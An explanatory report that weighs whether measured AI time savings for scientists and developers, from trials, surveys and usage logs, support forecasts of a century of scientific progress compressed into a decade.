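# Whether measured AI speedups of scientists signal a coming acceleration of discovery

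## What it would mean for discovery to accelerate

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the literature, write code, analyse data, draft papers and predict results that would otherwise require laboratory work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week and mostly spending it on more research. Economists and AI developers disagree about how such savings affect the pace of discovery. An acceleration of discovery is a lasting rise in the rate at which science produces new and reliable knowledge, and researchers can save a lot of time without such a rise. In the extreme case, called compressed progress, about one decade would bring as much scientific progress as many decades at the earlier pace.

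### A century in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would let biology and medicine achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would otherwise have achieved in 50 to 100. He called this the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years start when "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, can direct laboratory equipment, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In early 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still thought such a system might be one or two years away, or considerably further.

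Amodei estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing or genome sequencing. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and they often make them later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Amodei infers from this that a shortage of talent limits discovery, and that much more talent would raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. He thinks a hundredfold increase is unlikely because experiments take time and many have to be done in sequence. The evidence for the tenfold figure is thin because Amodei chose the cases, and almost any discovery looks overdue in hindsight.

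Amodei extends the forecast to neuroscience, including cures for most mental illness, but no further. He is less confident about economic growth, calling 20 percent a year in developing countries a "dream scenario". He also sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought make a broader forecast about technology as a whole. They judge a century of technological progress in a decade "more likely than not", provided that AI can substitute for human researchers and that there is no agreement to slow its development. They think AI systems will probably match the combined cognitive work of human researchers within two decades. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and particle physics and drug development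 least, because experiments there are slow or expensive. They argue that the average across fields could still reach a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none.

The two forecasts are less alike than their shared slogan suggests. Amodei's prediction centres on medicine, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development to be among the areas that lag. Amodei measures progress against what biologists would have discovered and cured without AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure it by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Biology could therefore advance by a century while productivity barely rose, and rapid progress in software and mathematics could meet MacAskill and Moorhouse's standard with little improvement in cancer treatment.

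### From a saved hour to a faster science

A gain can show up at four levels between a scientist's saved hour and either of those outcomes: the task, the project, the field and the economy. Part of it can be lost at each level.

The task speedup is how many times faster a defined piece of work goes with AI than without it. The main risk at this level is measuring the wrong thing. The hours users say they save may differ from the savings an experimenter measures against a comparison group, and an analysis that takes ten minutes to produce may take an afternoon to check. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported spending substantial time verifying AI output.

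A project consists of many tasks, and AI speeds up only some of them. The rest become bottlenecks that limit how fast the project can go. A chemist who generates hypotheses in half the time still waits for the same reactions. The survey found some signs of this. Scientists reported saving hours, but some of their extra output went into a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

Even if projects finish sooner, a field gains less than the number of finished projects implies when teams duplicate one another's work, reviewers cannot keep up, or researchers drift towards questions that AI handles well. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) formalises this last concern. It models firms that invent by combining existing ideas, with AI making distant ideas easier to combine. In the simulation, however, competition and the new openings created by each discovery can push firms back towards combinations close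 to what they already know. Beyond a certain share of automated tasks, further automation slows the growth of simulated knowledge. Because the simulation relies on assumed functional forms, it shows that the effect is possible but does not estimate its size.

The step from field to economy is the longest. A discovery has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and the rest of production has to keep pace. The economist Charles Jones calls the parts that do not keep pace "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti quantify this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) with a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in research and ordinary production. Growth accelerates for at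 least 75 years in their simulation, but output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and only 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. They describe the figures as very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate the pace of past automation.

### Level gains and lasting rises

Even a gain that survives all four steps may be of the wrong kind. A level gain lifts research output once, after which output grows at its old rate. An acceleration changes the rate itself. Economists separate the two with an equation called the idea production function, which Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses to interpret a century and a half of American growth. In the notation of MacAskill and Moorhouse it reads:

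$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the stock of knowledge, or the level of technology, and $\dot{A}$ is the amount that researchers add to it per year, so the left-hand side is the growth rate of knowledge. $S$ is research effort, which one can think of as the effective number of researchers. The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale. The exponent $\lambda$ describes what happens when more people work at the same time: at $\lambda = 1$, twice the effort gives twice the growth, and below 1 some of the extra effort goes into duplication. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If $\beta$ were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep knowledge growing at a fixed rate for ever. It appears to be well above zero; doubling the density of computer chips, for instance, now takes more than 18 times as many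 researchers as in the early 1970s, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

For knowledge to grow steadily, effort has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. Working that out gives a long-run growth rate of

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda\, g_S}{\beta}$$

where $g_S$ is the growth rate of research effort. The amount of effort has dropped out. Only its growth matters in the long run, which is the least intuitive feature of the model and the one on which most of the argument turns. The economist Matt Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, gives a version without symbols: if each step of progress makes invention twice as hard, and the number of inventors doubles every century, the world advances one step a century. To advance two steps a century, the number of inventors has to double every fifty years.

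MacAskill and Moorhouse set $\lambda$ at 0.75 and $\beta$ at 2.4, and assume research effort grows by 4 percent a year. Knowledge then grows by 1.25 percent a year. If AI doubled every researcher's effective effort overnight and never improved again, while the number of researchers kept growing as before, growth in knowledge would jump by a factor of $2^{0.75}$, or about 1.68, to 2.1 percent. But faster researchers would also use up the easier ideas faster, so growth would fall to 1.8 percent after ten years, 1.6 percent after twenty, and less than 1.4 percent after fifty. Knowledge would end up about 24 percent above the path it would otherwise have followed, a large gain in level equivalent to a permanent head start of about 17 years.

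The same calculation can be applied to the seven hours that scientists report saving. If every researcher in the world works a 40-hour week and saves seven hours of it, and the time saved on tasks carries over fully to the field, then researchers do in 33 hours what used to take 40, and effective effort rises by about 21 percent.

| Change in research effort | Growth of knowledge at once | Growth after ten years | Progress in the first ten years, at the old pace |
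|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the usual 4% a year | 1.25% | 1.25% | 10 years' worth |
| One-time rise of 21% | 1.44% | 1.39% | 11 years' worth |
| One-time doubling | 2.10% | 1.79% | 15 years' worth |
| 21.5-fold jump, then 40% growth a year | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100 years' worth |

Compressed progress, in the bottom row, needs a tenfold rate for the whole decade. Effort must first jump 21.5-fold to lift growth to 12.5 percent, then grow by 40 percent a year to keep it there. Together, the jump and the later growth multiply effort about 620 times in ten years. If the increase is spread over the decade with no initial jump, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort must double roughly every year.

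MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will easily pass that threshold. In their conservative scenario, once AI matches human researchers, total research effort grows fivefold every year and ten-million-fold over the decade, which in their model is enough for three hundred years of progress. The weak point is the assumption that thinking can replace everything else research needs, including laboratories and waiting time. They acknowledge this, but reply that AI would design far better experiments and that simulation could replace some of them. They also try a harsher equation, in which each doubling of effort adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold increase then yields growth of 19.6 percent a year, compared with the 15 percent needed for a tenfold acceleration from their 1.5 percent baseline. They concede that the two figures are close enough to leave the case unclear,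 especially since this equation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how well extra thought substitutes for extra experiments, which nobody has measured at anything like this scale.

Whether AI produces a one-time gain or a permanently higher growth rate depends on whether it keeps taking over more research tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) analyses the case in which research tasks complement one another, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If machines take over a fixed set of tasks and then stop, output reaches a higher level, but the long-run growth rate does not change. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the growth rate rises permanently, because the same researchers concentrate on an ever smaller set of tasks. If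 machines take over every research task, growth in the model accelerates without limit.

History so far fits the level gain better. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's point that many of the great inventions since the 1870s automated part of the work of research, yet American income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Perhaps each invention gave growth a temporary boost, and the economy needed all of them just to keep its pace. AI could be another such invention. It would differ if it came to replace researchers rather than assist them as earlier tools did, and the forecasts by Amodei and by MacAskill and Moorhouse depend on that condition.

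A measured speedup can therefore be accurate and still reveal little about the rate of discovery. Fifty years after the one-time doubling, a careful trial that gave AI to some scientists and withheld it from others would still show the tool doubling their output, although knowledge was by then growing barely faster than before the tool existed. The trial compares people with and without AI at one moment, while the rate of discovery depends on year-to-year changes in effective effort. A modest speedup today does not refute the century-in-a-decade claim either, because that claim concerns systems that can do a researcher's whole job. Repeated trials would provide more direct evidence for it if the speedup grew with successive generations of AI, on whole projects as well as single tasks.

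## What controlled trials find when researchers are given AI

A randomised controlled trial assigns AI to people or tasks at random, so the result does not depend on who likes the tool or how much time they think it saved. Few such trials have followed scientists doing research. The most detailed trials cover software development, which takes up a good part of the working week in many sciences.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

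*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The developers had spent an average of five years on their projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and set high standards for new contributions.

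Each developer listed tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. If so, they could choose any tool, or none if they didn't expect it to help. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured the time developers reported spending on each task, including any changes a reviewer asked for. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can inflate without anyone getting more done. Because these developers defined their tasks before the coin toss, writing longer code or splitting a job in two would not count as extra output.

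The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the 19 percent estimate adjusts for that. A 19 percent slowdown is equivalent to a task speedup of about 0.84x.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts were further off. The 34 economists predicted a 39 percent saving and the 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38 percent, even though METR offered to pay them for accuracy.

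These developers could tell long tasks from short ones reasonably well. Their forecasts of how long a task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual time. But they misjudged how AI affected that time, including whether AI increased or decreased it. The seven hours a week that scientists reported to Codreanu and colleagues could contain the same error.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. They also spent somewhat more time idle. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: over-optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size and complexity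 of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten project knowledge that the AI lacked. They caution that the sample is too small to test the explanations one by one.

Inexperience with the tool does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44 percent of the developers had tried Cursor before, but those with experience slowed down by a similar amount, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The setting is a more serious limit. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

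An earlier trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), found a large speedup on a small new project. Programmers had to write a simple web server as fast as they could, and those with GitHub's Copilot assistant were 56 percent faster by METR's account. The task was short and self-contained, and automatic tests decided when it was finished. Code for real projects has to do more than pass such tests. METR staff report in a March 2026 item in METR's *Notes* that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass them.

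### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and the table shows them alongside those of the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speedup |
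|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

At face value, the returning developers went from being slower with AI to being faster with it in less than a year. But both of the later intervals include zero, and METR also regards the data as an unreliable signal because a growing share of developers refused to join, not wanting to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably reduced participation. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent also said they were holding back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be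 done without AI.

Task times also became harder to measure. Some developers started an AI agent on one task and worked on another while it ran, so they could not say how long the first had taken. Others took on different kinds of work when they had AI, or wrote more tests and documentation, so a difference in hours no longer measured a difference in useful output. In a later survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately.

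METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound, because the missing people and tasks are the ones for which developers expected the largest gains. It also thinks developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. The lower-bound argument relies on developers' expectations, which the first trial had shown to be badly wrong.

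The blogger TFD (2026) partly tested those expectations in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD estimates a speedup of 6 percent across the whole sample and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The expectations were therefore somewhat predictive, and including the withheld tasks would probably have raised the average. A 12 percent speedup is still far smaller than finishing a twenty-hour job in two hours, though the withheld tasks may have been more extreme than any that developers submitted.

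### Two AI models on one task

The remedies METR considered included shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone does the same prescribed task. It tried a prescribed task in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further on new data. Participants were randomly assigned to use either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a task speedup of 1.8x.

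Everyone in the pilot used AI, so the 1.8x speedup compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 and doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people twice as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them about 3.6 times as fast. But the pilot's result is also consistent with Opus 4.6 slowing people down as much as the tools of early 2025 did, in which case Fable 5 makes them only about 1.5 times as fast.

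The design avoids the problem that spoiled the second developer trial, because nobody has to give up AI. It also provides direct evidence on whether the speedup grows from one generation of AI to the next. Opus 4.6 was in use at METR by early March 2026 and Fable 5 was available to developers by June, so the two models are only months apart.

A single script is a narrow basis for a trend, however, and this one suits AI well because anyone can run it and see whether it got faster. The 1.8x figure also depends on how quickly results improve over the eight hours. If the Opus 4.6 group had made most of its progress by the fifth hour and then stalled, a slightly better result with Fable 5 would look like a large time saving. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its papers.

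Doing a task faster may also not lead to more finished work. In June 2026 a US export-control order cut developers off from Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most went back to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard that treats the shutdown as a natural experiment. According to the article, losing the better model barely changed how much of the developers' code their projects accepted, while first adopting a coding agent was associated with a much larger increase. Developers did not lose access at random, and Opus 4.8 is a later model than the one in METR's pilot, so the two results do not contradict each other. They also measure different things, and accepted code is closer to finished work. The effect on a whole company is even harder to measure, and METR's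 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines it with access to internal evidence.

### AI feedback on 31,000 preprints

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, ran a much larger experiment, this one with working scientists. They collected papers posted between January and June 2024 on arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before journal publication. Within each of 150 fields, they randomly chose which papers would get feedback. Researchers whose papers were chosen received an email with a private link to comments from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The comments included a review of the paper, suggestions for other titles and a grammar check. The control group received nothing. Wang and colleagues then counted the revised versions that appeared within a month.

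The trial randomised 34,340 papers but excluded the 3,320 whose authors had posted a new version before the emails went out, since the feedback could not have caused those revisions. Among the remaining 31,020, papers with feedback averaged 0.044 revisions and those without it averaged 0.039. The difference of 0.005 revisions per paper is statistically significant and is a 12.55 percent rise over the baseline. The feedback therefore produced one extra revision for every 200 papers, or fewer than 80 across the 15,542 papers that received it.

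The emails arrived one to five months after authors had posted their papers, when many had presumably moved on to other work. The average includes authors who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments must have been larger. It is uncertain how much of the effect came from the comments themselves, because any email about an old paper might remind its author to update it. Wang and colleagues considered sending the control group an email without feedback, but thought authors would dismiss it as spam.

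They offer two reasons to think the comments mattered. First, the revisions tended to address substance rather than typing errors. Second, among authors who had previously used little AI in their writing, those who got feedback used slightly more of it over the following year than the control group did. A detection tool attributed 15.0 percent of the text in their abstracts to AI, compared with 14.2 percent in the control group. The second reason is weak, since an email that advertises an AI tool could raise AI use even among people who ignored the feedback.

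The estimated effect was larger among authors with less access to feedback from colleagues. Revisions rose by about 20 percent among authors based outside English-speaking countries and by 19 percent among those early in their careers, while the estimates for authors in English-speaking countries and for more experienced authors were close to zero. If this pattern is real, AI feedback mainly replaces comments that well-connected scientists already get from each other, and it would spread good practice more than it would speed up the leading groups. But Wang and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each group, and finding a significant effect in one group but not in another is poor evidence that the effects differ.

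The experiment shows that scientists sometimes act on unsolicited AI comments. It doesn't show that the revisions made their papers better or that they finished their work sooner. It used models from early 2024, and today's models might well get a stronger response.

### Novices in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners carry out laboratory work. They were concerned about safety and wanted to know whether AI helps beginners acquire skills that could be misused. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they worked alone on a series of biology tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. About half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google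 DeepMind and OpenAI. The people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With only nine successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on this outcome. The individual tasks are more informative. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They interpret this as a modest benefit, which is reasonable because participants with AI also tended to get further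 through the steps of each task, but the interval is consistent with no benefit.

The developers in METR's first trial finished nearly as optimistic about AI as they had started. In the laboratory trial, participants who had AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The trials may differ because a dish of dead cells is harder to misjudge than an afternoon of programming. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

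The trial provides little evidence about how AI affects professionals. Experienced biologists already have the manual skills these participants lacked, and might gain more from AI's help with planning or might need no help at all. Hong and colleagues describe earlier trials of hands-on laboratory work as rare, and either very short or limited to about ten people.

### The materials-discovery paper that MIT disowned

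For almost six months there seemed to be a much better study of professionals. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper about a company with more than 1,000 materials researchers. According to The Decoder, teams with AI produced 44 percent more new materials, filed 39 percent more patents and generated 17 percent more product innovations than teams without it. The study appeared to follow working scientists most of the way from their daily tasks to products, a much wider scope than that of any other study in this section.

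Many people believed it. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic all covered the findings, according to Futurism, and the MIT economists David Autor and Daron Acemoglu praised the work. Acemoglu, who had just shared a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic". The documents on the case in Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* include a March 2025 Congressional Research Service report on AI and work, which suggests the paper had also reached the researchers who brief the US Congress.

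After receiving complaints, MIT carried out a confidential internal review. On 16 May 2025 it announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and said it was speaking out because the paper was already influencing public debate. Toner-Rodgers is no longer at MIT.

MIT also doubts where the data came from, so a better statistical analysis could not make the results reliable. The 44 percent figure should carry no weight, even as a rough guide. Its withdrawal is not evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists, and leaves that question where it stood before November 2024.

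The remaining experiments on working scientists mostly concern writing about research. Wang and colleagues tested comments on preprints, and they cite a randomised study by Thakkar and colleagues of AI feedback in peer review. METR's participants did real technical work, but on tasks that took hours. None of these trials follows scientists with and without AI from a question to a confirmed result. Such a trial could take years, and it would be hard to find volunteers to work without AI, since many developers already refuse to give it up for tasks of a few hours.

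## What scientists report and what usage records show

Surveys and usage records cover far more scientists than the trials do, and whole working weeks instead of single tasks, but they have no comparison group. Scientists answering a survey have to imagine how their week would have gone without AI, and usage records cover only the work they did with it. AI companies run the largest studies because they hold the usage records.

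### The Google and MIT survey

Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, combined three sources for the September 2026 study behind the seven-hour figure. They took a sample of 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, Google's LLM, removed private and educational use, kept the occupations that do most research, and then picked out the scientific work within those. About 360,000 conversations remained, according to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). They also compiled an inventory of 2,690 specialised models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, and surveyed 637 active scientists in the United States and Britain.

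The logs and the inventory show that scientists use LLMs for general analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions within a field. Data analysis and modelling made up about 42 percent of Gemini's research use, ahead of writing.

The estimate of time saved comes only from the survey. Nearly three quarters of respondents said AI saved them time, on average 6.9 hours a week. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) makes clear that this average covers only the people who reported a net saving. If everyone else broke even, the average across the whole sample would be closer to five hours. DeepTech深科技 reports that respondents put nearly 30 percent of the saved time into producing more research, about 20 percent into experiments and data collection, and about 20 percent into harder questions.

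Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that this may have brought in too many frequent AI users. Almost 47 percent of the sample used AI every day and only 7 percent used it rarely or never. The bias probably inflates the hours saved, because people who get little from a tool tend to stop using it. It may also inflate the complaints about checking and backlogs, since heavy users have more output to check.

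### What seven hours a week can add

If a scientist works 45 hours a week, all on research, rather than the 40 assumed earlier, saving seven hours raises output to 45/38, or about 1.18 times the old level.

Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. Checking therefore takes up at least about 16 percent of the saving on average, since 46 percent of people lose at least a quarter of it and another 43 percent lose at least a tenth. Respondents reported net savings, so they may already have subtracted this time. The table shows the result if they did not.

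| Assumption | Hours gained per week | Output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| All seven hours go back into research | 7 | 1.18x |
| Checking takes 16 percent of the saving | 5.9 | 1.15x |
| The same, averaged over all respondents, with a quarter saving nothing | 4.4 | 1.11x |
| What a tenfold increase would need | 40.5 | 10x |

For tenfold output, the scientist would have to finish the old week's work in four and a half hours. The assumptions behind the table could be wrong in either direction, but no plausible correction would raise the gain from 1.18x to tenfold. Many scientists also teach and sit on committees, and someone with only 25 hours a week for research could gain as much as 1.39x. Counting hours saved also leaves out work that a scientist could not have done without AI, such as an analysis that would have needed a statistician. The calculation may also overstate the gain,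 because it assumes that the freed hours are as productive as the rest and that experiments keep pace. It also assumes that the reported seven hours are accurate, although METR's developers felt faster with AI while they were slower.

### Checking output and the queue of untested ideas

In an interview with Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu calls the work of checking AI output a "verification tax". This work depends on the field. A mathematician or computer scientist reads through a proof or a program. In the health and life sciences, where respondents spent the largest share of the time they saved on checking, it can mean testing a prediction in a laboratory. A biologist would have had to run some experiment anyway, so the survey figures mix new work created by AI with work that science always required. Codreanu expects some of the tax to remain however good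 the models get, because replication and clinical testing are part of the scientific method.

About 44 percent of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. When asked what limits research most, respondents most often chose physical experiments and data collection, with 24 percent choosing it overall and 30 percent in the physical sciences and engineering. Some 41 percent said they had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than three years earlier.

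These answers fit the idea that gains on early tasks do not carry through to finished projects. They would be stronger evidence if the survey had assessed the quality of the hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble that it did not, though he suspects many are worth considering. A shortage of experiments holds back discoveries only if the hypotheses waiting to be tested are good. How much of the backlog is due to AI is also unclear, because tighter budgets would make laboratories fall behind too, and the survey has no comparison group that went without AI.

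The survey gives mixed evidence on how AI affects which questions scientists choose. More than 60 percent said AI makes research agendas broader and more ambitious, but nearly half said it encourages safer, more incremental projects in their own work. Fewer than 30 percent said it made them more willing to take on risky projects. The answers about their own work deserve more weight, because scientists see their own choices directly and can only guess at other people's. Those answers are also the survey's closest match to the drift towards familiar combinations that *Bridging Distant Ideas* simulates.

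### OpenAI's study of academic scientists

In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji studied 1,819 academic scientists in an OpenAI programme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. They analysed 580,186 scientific messages sent between 20 August and 22 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). 251 participants also answered a survey.

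Reading and learning accounted for 27.7 percent of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication for 26.9 percent. Scientists asked the AI to do a piece of research from start to finish in only 0.4 percent of messages. They overwhelmingly used AI as an assistant, whereas the forecasts of a century of progress in a decade concern systems that replace the researcher.

Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests. Liao and colleagues counted a follow-up when the next scientific message in the same conversation, within seven days, asked for clarification, checking or revision. The rate was highest for writing, at 38 percent, and reached 34 percent for research software, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). The follow-up rate doesn't measure how often the output was wrong or how much scientists checked it. A scientist may ask for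 a revision because a good draft has given them a better idea, and the log doesn't record a scientist checking a result against a laboratory notebook. The survey gives clearer evidence about checking. When asked about difficulties with the programme, 45.4 percent of respondents named the time it takes to check and correct output, the most common answer. Google's respondents, who used a different mix of tools, reported a similar burden.

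Scientists also used ChatGPT to help choose what to study. About 68 percent sent at least three messages exploring or refining research ideas. In 23 percent of the messages about ideas, they asked the AI to propose the question. In most of the rest, they asked for help with a question or idea of their own. Liao says it is still unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), which cites coverage in the journal Nature.

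The survey's estimate of time saved looks much larger than Google's. Participants thought the same work at the same quality would take 1.9 times as long without AI, on average across eight kinds of research work. 智东西 gives a range from 1.35 times for research administration to 2.83 times for coding. If the 1.9 average applied to a whole 45-hour week, AI would be saving more than 40 hours, nearly six times what Google's respondents reported. The two results are compatible if the 1.9 applies only to work done with AI. A scientist who spends just under eight hours a week on work that would take about fifteen without AI saves seven hours. The rest of the week is unchanged, so total output rises by less than a fifth.

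OpenAI's participants are also unusually heavy users. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) counted nearly 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics from about 1.3 million people, or between six and seven each. The scientists in the November study averaged about 66 a week. The two counts define a scientific message differently, and the later one includes OpenAI's coding tool Codex, but these differences probably don't explain a tenfold gap. The participants had applied for free access to the company's best models, and those surveyed had then volunteered to answer questions about AI.

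### What the 98 percent expect

The most widely reported result is that 98 percent of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. Participants imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimated how long it would take with it. Of the 250 who answered, 97.6 percent estimated less than ten years. EconoTimes reports that about 72 percent expected to gain at least three years, including 21.6 percent who expected to gain seven or more.

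This is a forecast about an imaginary discovery, so it cannot be checked against an outcome and does not measure whether any real discovery came sooner. The forecast is also milder than the headline suggests. Under compressed progress, a discovery that would have taken ten years would take about one, a gain of nine years. At most 21.6 percent of respondents expected that, and probably far fewer did. The typical answer, a gain of three to seven years, implies research about 1.4 to 3.3 times as fast. A level gain could also bring one discovery forward by a few years.

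Respondents' reasons further weaken the forecast as independent evidence. 智东西 reports that OpenAI extracted 367 reasons from 224 written answers. Of these, 52 percent cited AI completing research tasks faster, and only 23 percent were about finding more promising questions. Most of the optimism therefore rests on the disputed assumption that faster tasks lead to faster discovery. The differences between fields are more informative. In mathematics and statistics, 31 percent thought a ten-year discovery could come within three years, compared with 28 percent in computer science and 10 percent in engineering. Expectations are highest where researchers can do and check most of the work on a computer.

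### What logs and self-reports can establish

Logs record what people did, even when they are reluctant to admit it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) gives the likely bias in self-reports as a reason for studying conversations directly. There is a particular reason to expect this bias in science. Most journals let authors use AI if they declare it, but few declare it, according to the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann, whom 许 quotes.

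But each company's logs cover only its own product, and they rank scientists' uses of AI differently. Data analysis is the largest use in Google's logs. In the OpenAI data described in Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (January 2026), writing was the largest use, and analysis and calculation were the smallest. The companies categorize messages differently and have different customers, so neither ranking describes science as a whole. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) adds a third data set, of 207,000 research sessions. Message counts are a poor measure of effort, because a one-line question counts as much as a request that takes an agent an hour. To protect privacy, OpenAI's team used software to label the messages and did not read them, so nobody could check the labels by hand.

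Surveys can cover what usage logs miss, including bench work, the use of rival products and the stage at which projects get stuck. They are reasonably good evidence that scientists find AI useful and that checking its output is a burden, but poor evidence of how much faster anyone works. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told Nature that people are bad at judging their own productivity, and that AI enthusiasts are especially bad at it.

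Both studies come from companies that sell the tools. All three leaders of the Google study work for Google or Google DeepMind. Shan works for OpenAI, Chatterji is at both Duke University and OpenAI, and Liao is a Berkeley researcher whom OpenAI's paper lists as a paid contractor. OpenAI released its findings on the same day that *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced the programme would expand to as many as 200,000 researchers.

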